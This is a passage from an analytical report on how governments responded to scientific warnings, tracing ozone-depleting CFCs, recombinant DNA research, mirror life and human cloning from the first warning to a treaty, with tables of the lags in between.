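Once the cause was clear, governments moved quickly. In London in June 1990, they agreed to phase out CFCs altogether by 2000. If current policies continue, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the 2022 UN assessment cited in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Unusual weather made the 2026 hole the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, but NOAA (2026), the US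 atmospheric agency, still expects recovery later this century.

### Partial agreement among the scientists

In 1985 atmospheric scientists agreed that CFCs were accumulating, that they would stay in the air for decades, and that chlorine destroys ozone. They disagreed on how much ozone the world would lose. Global measurements showed no clear decline, and forecasts of the loss had fallen from 16 per cent to 2 per cent and were changing again as researchers revised the reaction rates in their models.

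Nobody could explain the hole because the models left out the chemistry that produced it. Molina and Rowland had included only reactions between gases, and noted in 1974 that almost nothing was known about how chlorine might react on solid particles. Particles in very cold, high clouds over the Antarctic make chlorine far more destructive. Most of Molina and Rowland's colleagues did not pay attention to the gap in knowledge until an unexpected observation eleven years later.

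To act, governments needed to believe that the mechanism was real and that the gases lasted so long that waiting for measurable damage would make further damage unavoidable. They also needed a forecast of production, which was a matter of economics as much as chemistry. The models of the early 1980s predicted modest ozone losses if emissions stayed level and serious losses if they grew by a few per cent a year. DuPont's own scientists reviewed the evidence in the summer of 1986 and found that continued growth would significantly reduce ozone in almost every scenario they tested.

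That was enough to justify a freeze, but the 50 per cent cut was a compromise between delegations, not a figure derived from the science. EPA officials said production would have to fall by 85 per cent at once just to stop chlorine from building up, whereas DuPont argued that current emissions posed no imminent danger. Governments could accept a somewhat arbitrary figure more easily because the protocol provided for regular scientific reviews and allowed the parties to tighten the cuts later without negotiating a new treaty.

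### Experts, national interests and industry

In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), Haas gives most of the credit for the CFC rules to an epistemic community, a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials. He argues that its members gathered the evidence, passed it to governments and manufacturers, and influenced both the timing and the strictness of the rules. They did so by persuading individuals and taking over some decision-making channels. In his view, their most important achievement was winning over the United States and DuPont, whose new positions then changed the choices facing everyone else.

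A good deal of evidence fits Haas's theory. The same few dozen researchers wrote the international assessments and advised UNEP, and DuPont employed an atmospheric scientist, Mack McFarland, who later sat on the panel that confirmed ozone loss over the northern hemisphere. But Haas draws the network widely. A chart based on his work, UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, includes Molina, Rowland and Farman, and also Benedick and John Negroponte, the assistant secretary of state above him. Counting the officials who ran American policy as members makes it almost certain that members will be found to have influenced policy. The theory also does not easily explain why British and French officials, who could read the same assessments as the Americans, drew far more cautious conclusions from them.

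National interests explain that difference better. *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy* (Sprinz and Vaahtoranta, 1994) sorted countries by how vulnerable they were to a problem and how much it would cost them to reduce it. It predicted that vulnerable countries with low costs would push for strict rules, countries with little to fear and high costs would resist, and the rest would fall in between. For ozone, it used skin cancer rates as a measure of vulnerability. *National Self-interest* (Sprinz and Vaahtoranta, 2002) reported that the predictions largely held for ozone, but that for acid rain in Europe the theory explained only the positions of countries that pushed for controls.

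The two exceptions to Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's scheme in the ozone case were important countries. The scheme classed West Germany as a likely opponent of controls and the United States as an intermediate, yet both backed large reductions by the end of the talks. Geography and cost did not settle American policy. The administration was still arguing over its position in the spring of 1987, when newspapers reported that the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, had suggested hats and sunglasses as an alternative to a treaty. Skin cancer rates cannot explain a change within two years either, because they barely move in that time. Expected costs can change quickly, and Sprinz and Vaahtoranta found that governments accepted stricter rules as those costs fell.

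Much of that expected cost depended on what a few chemical companies said they could make. According to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005), DuPont had spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s and had found several that worked but cost too much to compete with CFCs. In September 1986, after its internal review, the company announced it would support an international limit on CFC production. In its *DuPont position statement on the chlorofluorocarbon/ozone/greenhouse issues* (1986), it estimated that with the right incentives the industry could introduce alternatives in volume in about five years. Falkner writes that DuPont single-handedly destroyed the industry's united front against controls, although the French producer Atochem opposed the treaty until the negotiations ended.

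Maxwell and Briscoe think profit had a lot to do with American producers' support for restricting CFCs. The aerosol ban had left the producers with too many factories, and the real price of CFCs had not risen in more than a decade. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large firms had the engineering skill to make them. Customers would not pay the higher price while CFCs remained available, so the market for substitutes depended on governments restricting CFCs. Buyers had little reason to oppose restrictions, since CFCs were a small part of the cost of a refrigerator.

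DuPont's executives always said that they had followed the science, and the commercial argument also has limits. The company asked for a cap and regarded immediate cuts as unjustified. It wanted 20 or 30 years for the transition, while the EPA wanted ten. Greenpeace's pamphlet *Du Pont* quotes a letter that DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, sent to US senators on 4 March 1988, nearly six months after Montreal, saying that the evidence did not point to a need for dramatic reductions. Later that month, after the panel on which McFarland sat had published its findings, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. If its main aim had been to create a market for substitutes, it would hardly have waited for that report. More likely, DuPont had decided by 1986 that it could live with regulation, and preferred a moderate treaty that also bound its European rivals over a strict American law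 that did not.

Further American controls on CFCs were a realistic prospect by early 1987. The Natural Resources Defense Council had sued the EPA, which was committed to deciding on further controls that year, and senators had introduced bills to restrict imports from countries without comparable rules. European and Japanese exporters could therefore face restrictions in the American market with or without a treaty. None of the bills had passed when the protocol was signed, so their influence can only be inferred, but the protocol included a similar trade restriction. Its parties had to stop importing CFCs from countries that stayed out, which gave reluctant governments a reason to join and removed the advantage of staying out to attract CFC factories.

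Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that scientific knowledge, political pressure and economic incentives were all necessary. A single success cannot prove that, but the order of events suggests what each contributed. Expert warnings put ozone on the agenda without a disaster or industry support. Eight years of expert meetings then produced a convention that set no limits. The limits followed within a year of DuPont's change of position, when the United States, which had the most leverage over other countries, wanted its competitors to accept the same restrictions as its own firms.

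### Dates and lags

The Vienna Convention was the first binding global instrument on ozone. Its treaty lag is best compared with that of the 1992 climate convention, which also set no binding limits on emissions. The Montreal Protocol is a better match for the 1963 test ban, since both restricted what states could do.

| | Vienna Convention | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Warning date | 28 June 1974 | 28 June 1974 |
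| Agenda entry | March 1977 | March 1977 |
| Negotiating mandate | May 1981, by UNEP's Governing Council | March 1985, by resolution of the Vienna conference |
| Binding global instrument | 22 March 1985 | 16 September 1987 |
| Agenda lag | 2 years 8 months | 2 years 8 months |
| Treaty lag | 8 years | 10 years 6 months |
| Negotiation time | 3 years 2 months, from January 1982 | 9 months, from December 1986 |

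## Recombinant DNA, 1973–2000

Unlike the atomic scientists and the ozone chemists, biologists working with recombinant DNA were able to pause their own riskiest experiments, write safety rules and see laboratories in many countries adopt them. Governments never negotiated a treaty on those experiments. In January 2000, more than 26 years after the first warning, they agreed on the Cartagena Protocol, a global treaty on modified organisms that mainly concerns seeds and crops that cross borders.

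### Joining genes from different species

Recombinant DNA is genetic material joined from different sources, often from species that cannot breed with each other. In the early 1970s biochemists learned to cut DNA at chosen places with enzymes taken from bacteria, and to join the pieces with another enzyme. They could then insert a gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium copies along with its own chromosome, and put the plasmid into the common gut bacterium *E. coli*. Each time the bacterium divided, it copied the foreign gene too. Cohen describes in *The Manipulation of Genes* how he and his colleagues put genes into *E. coli* from an unrelated bacterium and then from a toad. The method raised the prospect of producing human proteins such as insulin cheaply.

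*E. coli* was a convenient host because biologists knew it well, but it also lives in the human intestine and exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. A modified strain might leave the laboratory inside a worker, spread to other people and pass on a gene for a toxin or a piece of a tumour virus, though nobody knew how likely this was. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to modify *E. coli* with DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, but he postponed the experiment in 1971 after a colleague at another laboratory objected.

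### The warning and the pause

In June 1973 biologists at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids, in New Hampshire, heard that the recombinant DNA method worked well enough for many laboratories to use. A majority voted to send a letter of concern to the National Academy of Sciences, and a narrower majority voted to publish it. In the letter, the conference's co-chairs, Maxine Singer of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Dieter Soll of Yale, warned that some hybrid molecules could endanger laboratory workers and the public, and asked for a committee to study the problem. *Science* printed the letter on 21 September 1973. A month later The Spectator (1973) reported it to British readers, along with one biologist's caution that the risks were hypothetical and that the body has defences against foreign DNA.

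The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974. On 26 July, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment. The first gave bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not naturally carry. The second joined DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. They asked colleagues only to think carefully before inserting other animal genes.

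According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the pause was the first of its kind in science, and everyone observed it despite protests from many researchers. It covered only a small part of the field, relatively few laboratories had the skills to break it, and it was to last only until an international conference early the next year.

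### Asilomar

The conference met from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 scientists attended, roughly a third of them from outside the United States, along with a few lawyers and a group of journalists who had agreed to publish nothing until it ended. The organisers had left out the ethics of altering human genes and the use of the technique for biological weapons. They wanted the participants to settle only whether the paused experiments could resume and with what precautions.

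The participants disagreed sharply for three days. James Watson, who had signed the letter asking for the pause, now wanted to end it. On the last evening, lawyers explained that a scientist whose organism injured someone could be sued, which helped the participants reach agreement. The next morning, nearly everyone approved a statement allowing most of the work to go ahead if the strength of the containment matched the estimated risk of the experiment. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) later published the statement in *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*.

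Containment took two forms. Physical containment meant equipment and working habits, ranging from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories. Biological containment, which was newer, meant using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory and plasmids that could not easily move to other hosts. Swapping genes between bacteria that already exchange them in nature needed only minimal precautions. Inserting random pieces of DNA from mammals or birds called for moderate physical containment and a weakened host, because such DNA might include hidden tumour viruses. Experiments had to wait if they involved DNA from very dangerous pathogens, toxin genes, or cultures of more than ten litres that might make harmful products.

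The risk estimates behind this scale were mostly guesses. The participants treated DNA as more dangerous the more closely its source was related to humans, a plausible but untested assumption. The scheme could still work because any experiment could be moved up or down the scale as experience accumulated.

### Rules without a treaty

On 23 June 1976 NIH issued detailed guidelines based on the Asilomar principles but stricter in several respects. They defined four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment, and banned some experiments. They applied only to NIH-funded researchers, who could lose their grants for violations. Companies complied voluntarily. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to make the rules legally binding on everyone, but none passed.

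A British government working party under the botanist Eric Ashby reported a month before Asilomar, and a second, under Robert Williams, proposed a code of practice in August 1976. The government then created a Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, which included trade unionists and representatives of the public, to review experiments one by one. From 1978 British laboratories were legally required to notify the authorities of such work. Most other countries with active laboratories copied the American or the British model; West Germany issued guidelines in 1978 and Japan in 1979.

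Scientists did much to spread the rules from country to country. The same researchers sat on national committees, visited each other's laboratories and wanted to publish in the same journals, so a country with no rules risked making its own biologists look irresponsible. In 1976 the International Council of Scientific Unions, a federation of scientific bodies, set up the Committee on Genetic Experimentation (COGENE) to compare national guidelines, collect evidence on risks and advise countries that had no rules. Its members represented scientific organisations rather than governments, so its work does not count as agenda entry, although it did much of what an intergovernmental expert group would have done.

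Meanwhile, estimates of the danger were falling. In June 1977, infectious disease specialists meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that adding foreign genes would not turn the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* into an epidemic germ. To test one of the original fears, NIH researchers then put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* in a maximum-containment laboratory and gave the bacteria to mice, which almost never became infected with the virus. Biologists had also discovered that animal genes contain stretches that bacteria cannot remove, so bacteria usually cannot read these genes. NIH relaxed its guidelines from January 1979 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s.

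Governments took up recombinant DNA together only when they were already loosening their rules. The European Commission proposed a binding directive in 1978 but withdrew it, and on 30 June 1982 the Community's member governments instead adopted a non-binding recommendation that laboratories should register recombinant DNA work. In 1983 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, convened government experts. Their 1986 report, *Recombinant DNA Safety Considerations*, found no scientific reason for laws aimed specifically at the technique. It recommended ordinary good practice for low-risk industrial production, and step-by-step testing before anyone released modified organisms into the environment.

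### From biodiversity to trade

By then the notable disputes had moved from the laboratory to the field, where companies were testing modified crops. Many developing countries feared that foreign firms would use them as test sites because they had no rules of their own. They pressed for a safety protocol during the talks on the Convention on Biological Diversity, which opened for signature in June 1992. The convention required its members to control the risks of modified organisms at home and to consider whether they needed a protocol on transferring such organisms between countries.

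In November 1995 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity decided to negotiate a biosafety protocol, and a working group first met in Denmark in July 1996. That year American farmers began planting modified soybeans and maize on a large scale, so the talks became an argument about exports. The United States, Canada, Australia, Argentina, Chile and Uruguay, known as the Miami Group, opposed rules that would let importers refuse grain shipments. Most developing countries wanted strict control, and European governments, whose consumers distrusted modified food, wanted the right to act on incomplete evidence. The United States had not ratified the convention, so it could not vote, but it influenced the talks through its allies. Talks in Cartagena, Colombia, broke down in February 1999. Governments adopted the protocol in Montreal on 29 January 2000.

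Under the Cartagena Protocol, an exporter must get the importing country's consent before the first shipment of a living modified organism intended for release into the environment, such as seed. The importer may refuse even if the science is uncertain. Modified grain for food or animal feed is exempt from this procedure and faces lighter rules on information and labelling. This exemption was the main concession to the exporters. Organisms destined for contained use are also exempt, so the protocol's central procedure does not apply to the laboratory work that worried biologists in 1973. The United States, Canada, Australia and Argentina have never joined.

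### Why governments had so little to do

Biologists could regulate recombinant DNA research themselves because, at the start, only they could do the research. Nearly all of them worked in universities and public institutes and depended on a few funding agencies. Most experiments needed only modest precautions and a weakened strain that laboratories could share, so researchers gave up little by complying. The laboratories caused no documented illness that might have led the public to demand stricter rules. Chemists could warn about CFCs but could not regulate them in the same way, because companies made them and substitutes were expensive.

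The episode also fits Haas's theory of epistemic communities better than ozone does, since experts in different countries agreed on a remedy and could apply it without first persuading ministers. But their self-regulation partly removed the reason for international talks, because officials could adopt guidelines that others had already written. The long wait before governments met is therefore poor evidence that they neglected the risk.

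Critics have objected to this arrangement since 1975. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause. Later critics added that the organisers had defined the problem as laboratory safety, which made biologists the obvious people to solve it, and had excluded the harder moral questions. The omission of weapons looks worse in hindsight, because the Soviet Union sent scientists to Asilomar at about the time it was building a secret programme that would use genetic engineering to make more dangerous germs.

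Berg replied that a wider agenda would have prevented any agreement in three and a half days. He also argued that the scientists won trust by letting the press in and by acting before anyone was hurt. The public gained a say later, most famously in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a panel of residents studied the issue for months before allowing Harvard's experiments to proceed with extra safeguards. A treaty banning biological weapons had been open for signature since 1972, and a meeting of biologists could hardly have stopped the Soviet programme. Berg's reply is convincing about laboratory accidents but weaker for uses that some scientists want and others think wrong, as the birth of gene-edited babies in China in 2018 showed.

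### The warning about mirror life

In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists from nine countries published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science* that resembled the Berg letter. The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains the risk. Many biological molecules could exist in two forms, like left and right hands, but living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Immune systems, most antibiotics and the viruses that prey on bacteria recognise their targets by shape, so they might fail against it. The bacterium could then infect people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment like an invasive species.

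The *Science* group asked colleagues not to make mirror bacteria, "even those with engineered biocontainment measures", unless compelling evidence showed that they would not be exceptionally dangerous. One member, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, gave up her work towards a mirror cell, much as Berg had postponed his experiment.

Some differences from 1974 make restraint easier, and others make it harder. Nobody can make a mirror organism yet, and WHO reports an estimate that it will take at least a decade. Researchers would also lose little by giving up mirror bacteria, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules, including possible drugs, without them. But biologists eased the recombinant DNA rules partly by building the feared organisms in sealed laboratories and testing them. The *Science* group rules out that experiment, so researchers must settle the dispute indirectly,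 for example by studying how immune systems react to single mirror molecules.

Scientists disagree about how dangerous mirror life would be. In BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, the biochemist David Perrin points to animal studies in which short mirror proteins provoked strong immune responses, and notes that several common antibiotics do not depend on handedness. Speakers at a US National Academies workshop thought it was too early to choose measures for reducing the risk. Scientists also disagree about where research should stop. Some would prohibit building a mirror ribosome, the structure that assembles a cell's proteins, while others value it as a way to manufacture mirror drugs.

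Scientific bodies took up the warning quickly. Researchers held conferences on the subject, and at a 2025 meeting marking fifty years since Asilomar, participants signed a statement against creating mirror life. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium, while Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research open to misuse. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, has convened an international panel to recommend policies. The panel's four co-chairs, listed in Carnegie's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, include the president of the European Research Council and a senior figure from the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

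Several intergovernmental organisations have responded through their staff or advisers. WHO published its explanation in February 2026. In March the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board argued in *Mirror Life* for a dedicated global forum to set red lines. According to the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Advances and risks in mirror life research*, ethics advisers to the European Commission included the subject in a horizon scan that October. Governments themselves made no decision in any of these cases, so none is an agenda entry.

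Governments came closest to a decision on mirror life at the end of October 2026, when members of the Convention on Biological Diversity met in Yerevan. The convention's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) lists synthetic biology, the broader field that includes mirror life, among the subjects of their decisions. A decision on the whole field does not make mirror life a separate agenda item. The members had already noted in 2016 that the Cartagena Protocol might cover organisms made by synthetic biology, but its main procedure governs shipments and would not stop anyone from creating a mirror cell.

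A looser standard could give a different answer. In 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked forecasters whether official proceedings of WHO, the G7, the G20 or the Biological Weapons Convention would formally address mirror organisms as a biosecurity concern by the end of 2030 (*Will mirror organisms be formally addressed as a biosecurity concern*, 2025). A WHO expert report or guidance document would have counted as a yes.

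Self-regulation may not be enough for mirror life. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds, and that some researchers or governments may reject the warning. They want the United States to approach China early and to start work on treaties now because they take so long. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that governments created the atomic energy commission unusually quickly, in January 1946, but were still late because the bomb already existed. Governments could take ten years to put mirror life on their agenda and still be earlier, relative to the technology, than they were with the bomb.

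### Dates and lags

The 1973 letter counts as the warning because it was public and named both the technique and those at risk. Starting from the Berg letter, which described the danger more fully, would shorten the agenda lag by ten months. The European Community's recommendation counts as agenda entry because it was the first clear decision by a group of governments, although the Community was a regional body.

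This report counts the Cartagena Protocol because it is the first binding global agreement devoted to modified organisms. The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity includes a duty to control them, but only as one clause in a broader treaty. Counting that convention instead would cut the treaty lag to just under ten years. If only a treaty on laboratory experiments counted, the lag would be at least 44 years and still growing.

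For mirror life, the time is counted from the 2024 article, which accompanied the first thorough assessment of the risk. Scientists had raised the possibility in *Science* as early as 1992, and counting from then would add about 32 years.

| | Recombinant DNA | Mirror life, as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning date | 21 September 1973 | 12 December 2024 |
| Agenda entry | 30 June 1982 | None yet |
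| Negotiating mandate | November 1995, by the members of the biodiversity convention | None yet |
| Binding global instrument | 29 January 2000 | None yet |
| Agenda lag | 8 years 9 months | At least 1 year 11 months |
| Treaty lag | 17 years 7 months | Not yet started |
| Negotiation time | 3 years 6 months, from July 1996 | Not yet started |

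## Human cloning, 1997–2005

In February 1997, researchers in Scotland announced Dolly, a cloned sheep, which suggested that cloning people might be possible. Governments condemned human cloning within weeks. Biologists had written the first rules for recombinant DNA themselves, but this time politicians did not wait for scientists to propose anything. European governments opened a treaty banning human cloning less than eleven months after the announcement. Almost every government said it wanted a worldwide ban too, but the UN's attempt to write one, from 2001 to 2005, produced only a non-binding declaration that fewer than half of UN members voted for.

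### A warning in 1971 and a sheep in 1997

To clone an animal, a scientist replaces the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of a body cell. If the egg develops, the offspring has almost exactly the same genes as the animal that supplied the cell. The British biologist John Gurdon had cloned frogs from tadpole cells by the early 1960s. In May 1971 James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, warned in *The Atlantic* that somebody would eventually try to clone a person. He thought the question too important to leave to scientists and doctors, and suggested that an international discussion might lead to a worldwide ban.

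Governments did not take up the suggestion. Attempts to clone mammals kept failing, and in 1984 two embryologists concluded in *Science* that simple nuclear transfer could not do it. In 1992 a WHO meeting listed human cloning among the kinds of experiment that should be prohibited, according to The Pharma Letter's *WHO Calls For Ban On Human Cloning* (1997), but that did not lead governments to a joint decision either.

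Ian Wilmut and his colleagues at the Roslin Institute, near Edinburgh, cloned Dolly the sheep from an udder cell of a six-year-old ewe. She was the only lamb from 277 attempts. *Nature* published the result on 27 February 1997, a few days after newspapers had broken the story. Dolly had harmed nobody, so she does not meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event, and campaigners had no victims to point to, as they had after the Castle Bravo fallout. But the demonstration was startling and easy to understand, and people who saw a photograph of the sheep could work out that human cloning might come next.

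WHO's director-general, Hiroshi Nakajima, called human cloning ethically unacceptable in March. On 14 May WHO's member states said much the same in a resolution at the World Health Assembly. Raghavan (1997), in *Human Cloning Unacceptable, Other Cloning Perhaps*, complained that they seemed to have left open some wider questions about genetics, including patents. In its *WMA Resolution on Cloning* (1997), the World Medical Association asked doctors and researchers to abstain voluntarily, much as biologists had done before Asilomar. In June the leaders of the G8, the seven largest industrial democracies and Russia, agreed in Denver that countries should prohibit using the Dolly technique to create a child. On 11 November UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural organisation, adopted a declaration on the human genome saying that states should not permit reproductive cloning. UNESCO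 had started work on that text in 1993, so governments only had to add cloning to a nearly finished document.

Condemnation came quickly partly because no army or large company wanted to clone people and none of these texts was legally binding. Experts also had no serious dispute about the immediate danger. Philosophers disagreed about whether cloning would be wrong in principle, but Langlois (2017), in *The global governance of human cloning*, notes that people on both sides mostly thought it unethical to attempt at the time, given how often animal cloning failed and the risks to mother and child.

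### The first binding ban

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, had opened a convention on biomedicine for signature in April 1997. Its members then wrote a protocol adding a ban on cloning, which opened for signature in Paris on 12 January 1998 (Council of Europe, *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol*, 1998). Nineteen states signed that day.

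The protocol prohibits any intervention that aims to create a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. It lets each country decide whether an embryo is a human being, so governments with opposing views on that question could sign it. The Netherlands, for example, declared that it took "human being" to mean only people who have been born.

The ban covered only part of Europe. A minister told the UK Parliament that Britain had not signed the biomedicine convention, which a state had to sign before it could sign the protocol. By 2017, 23 of the Council's 47 members had ratified the protocol, according to Langlois.

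### The UN splits over embryos

In 2001 France and Germany asked the General Assembly for a worldwide treaty against reproductive cloning, meaning the use of cloning to produce a baby. A few fertility doctors had already announced that they would try it. On 12 December the Assembly created a committee open to all states, but did not tell it to write a treaty. According to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*, the committee was to agree on a mandate before negotiations could open. Delegates met for a week in February 2002, heard five experts on genetics and bioethics, and never agreed on the mandate.

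Governments could not agree on what to do about therapeutic cloning, which begins the same way as reproductive cloning. Scientists let the cloned embryo grow for a few days and then take stem cells from it, hoping to grow tissue that a patient's body will not reject. This destroys the embryo, and no pregnancy follows. In 2003 Costa Rica, the United States and 43 other countries, including Italy, Spain and the Philippines, sponsored a draft resolution aimed at a ban on all human cloning. Belgium and 13 others, including Britain, China and Japan, wanted a treaty against reproductive cloning that left decisions about research to national governments. The Washington Times (2003) pointed out that the American-backed text would have been stricter than American law. The House of Representatives had passed a total ban in 2001, but the Senate had not.

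On 6 November 2003 Iran, speaking for the 57 members of the Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone the whole subject for two years. The committee passed the motion by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. Belgium supported it because it preferred a delay to a vote its side might lose, and France and Germany voted to postpone the treaty they had proposed. In December the full Assembly shortened the delay to one year.

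The committee was still divided when it debated cloning in October 2004. According to the United Nations record, Indonesia's delegate said that no issue was as divisive as cloning, but that all states wanted a binding ban on reproductive cloning. In November the delegates gave up on a treaty and turned to a declaration, which a working group finished in three days of meetings the following February.

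The General Assembly adopted the *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* (2005) on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions and 36 members absent. The Washington Times (2005) reported that the American government had worked for it behind the scenes but had taken no public role. Britain, China and France voted against. Germany, which had originally sponsored the treaty with France, voted in favour. The declaration calls on states to ban all human cloning "inasmuch as" it conflicts with human dignity and with protecting human life. Since "inasmuch as" can mean "to the extent that", a government that allows therapeutic cloning can argue that its research conflicts with neither.

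### How the wider ban cost the treaty

Both camps wanted to outlaw the creation of cloned babies, but each preferred no treaty to the other's. Governments that regarded an embryo as a human life thought a ban on reproductive cloning alone would be worse than no treaty, because it implied that laboratories could make cloned embryos as long as they destroyed them. Britain opposed a total ban because it would have outlawed therapeutic cloning research, which Britain had legalised in 2001.

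Costa Rica's side might well have won a vote on the total ban in 2003, since the motion to postpone passed by a single vote. But several of the countries best able to clone a human embryo, including Britain, China, Japan and South Korea, opposed the ban and could have stayed out of the treaty. It would have applied mostly to countries with no laboratories able to do such work.

Besides their moral objections, supporters of the total ban argued that once laboratories held cloned embryos, nobody could be sure of stopping a doctor from implanting one. They also had a tactical reason to oppose a treaty on reproductive cloning alone. Alarm about cloned babies gave them their best chance of getting a ban on embryo research, and a narrow treaty would have removed that chance. France and Germany had wanted to ban reproductive cloning first, since governments agreed on that, and debate research later.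 The European protocol suggests that this could have worked, although its drafters had far fewer governments to satisfy.

JURIST's *UN human cloning negotiations take new direction* (2005) attributed the collapse to the American attempt to widen the treaty. That is probably right about 2004, but it cannot explain why nobody revived the narrow treaty afterwards. Langlois followed a second attempt, at UNESCO, whose bioethics experts reconsidered the question from 2008. Their working group recommended a convention against reproductive cloning in 2008, thought one premature in 2009 and wanted one again in 2010. By 2011 it was proposing to leave embryo research to national law, roughly what Belgium's side had asked for. Governments still weren't interested. When Germany and Brazil said that a treaty would be premature, one expert asked why they had thought it timely in 2001. UNESCO dropped the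 subject in 2011. In 2015 a committee of its member states called a new recommendation for a ban "pertinent and timely", but Langlois found no practical progress by 2017.

By then the momentum that Dolly had created was gone, so the widening probably did harm mainly through delay. States argued until they had lost interest in a treaty that they might otherwise have finished by 2003.

### Whether the failure mattered

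Nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human. Clonaid, a company linked to a religious sect, announced one in December 2002 but never produced the child or a DNA test. Many countries have passed their own bans, which partly served in place of a treaty. It is hard to say how much these bans helped prevent human cloning, because cloning a person would also be very difficult and few people want it. Chinese scientists did not clone monkeys by the method used for Dolly the sheep until 2018, and then only from fetal cells.

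Legal gaps remain. The United States has no federal law against reproductive cloning. Langlois points out that most national bans specify the technique used to create Dolly, so they may not cover newer ones. UNESCO's experts worried about developing countries with no rules, where a treaty would have helped most. But a clinic would still need a reliable way to clone humans, and the UN's failure to agree on a treaty has done no visible harm so far.

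The dispute over embryos also matters much less now. In 2006 and 2007 scientists learned to turn ordinary adult cells into cells very similar to embryonic stem cells, which gave medicine a source of matched tissue without cloning. Governments could now agree on the narrow treaty more easily, but they have less reason to pursue it.

### Gene-edited babies

Cloning would copy a person's genes, whereas heritable genome editing would change genes in an egg, sperm or embryo in ways the child could pass on. In the countries that joined it, the 1997 biomedicine convention already allowed changes to the human genome only if they were not meant to pass to descendants (Article 13, quoted in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Council of Europe Convention on Biomedicine and Human Rights, 1998*). The rule was easy to accept because nobody could yet make heritable changes well. CRISPR, a much cheaper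 and more precise tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, arrived in 2012, and in March 2015 groups of scientists warned in *Nature* and *Science* against using it to make babies.

On 25 November 2018 news broke that the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui had edited human embryos to resist HIV, and he said that twin girls had been born from them. There is no proof that the editing protected the girls, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Just over a week after the news broke, WHO announced an expert panel, as CNN's *WHO panel to address complex issues around gene editing* (2018) reported. The panel first met in March 2019 and called it irresponsible for anyone to proceed with such work. That July WHO's director-general said that regulators in all countries should not allow any more of it.

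WHO published the panel's final advice in July 2021 as *Human Genome Editing*. The advice covered nine areas, including registries of experiments and the reporting of illegal ones. It asked WHO to convene national regulators to discuss whether international agreements were feasible, but did not propose a treaty. It also warned against giving WHO tasks without the money to do them.

Governments responded more weakly to the birth of gene-edited children than to the cloning of a sheep. WHO's members passed a resolution within eleven weeks of the news of Dolly, and Europe had a treaty in under a year. After the Chinese announcement, WHO relied on outside experts, and its members opened no treaty talks. One likely reason is that governments agreed that nobody should ever clone a baby, but they agree only that nobody should use heritable editing yet. Scientists who see heritable editing as a way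 to prevent inherited disease do not want a permanent ban.

In May 2025 three organisations of cell and gene therapy researchers and companies asked for a ten-year international moratorium. Others are preparing for editing to be allowed. Scientists have since edited human embryos at the single-cell stage, according to *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026). *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reported that a New York company, Origin Genomics, hopes to show that the benefits outweigh the risks.

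National rules on heritable genome editing are unsettled. South Africa's health research ethics council added a section on the subject to its 2024 guidelines and withdrew the section in 2025, after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates objected. A national meeting in Pretoria in October 2026 reached no decision, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026). One legal scholar there argued that the constitution's protection of reproductive choice should cover editing, so that the state would have to justify any restriction. The geneticist Michèle Ramsay thought editing might eventually help the very few couples whose every embryo would inherit a disorder, since embryo testing already helps most others. Safety is still the obstacle, because a laboratory can check some of an embryo's cells for errors but checking all of them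 would destroy it. No country's law explicitly permits heritable editing.

### Dates and lags

The agenda lag starts with Watson's 1971 article because it was a public, specific warning from an expert. Governments ignored this forecast for 26 years, then reacted within eleven weeks when Dolly demonstrated the technique. Counting from Dolly would make cloning the fastest of the nine cases, ahead of atomic weapons.

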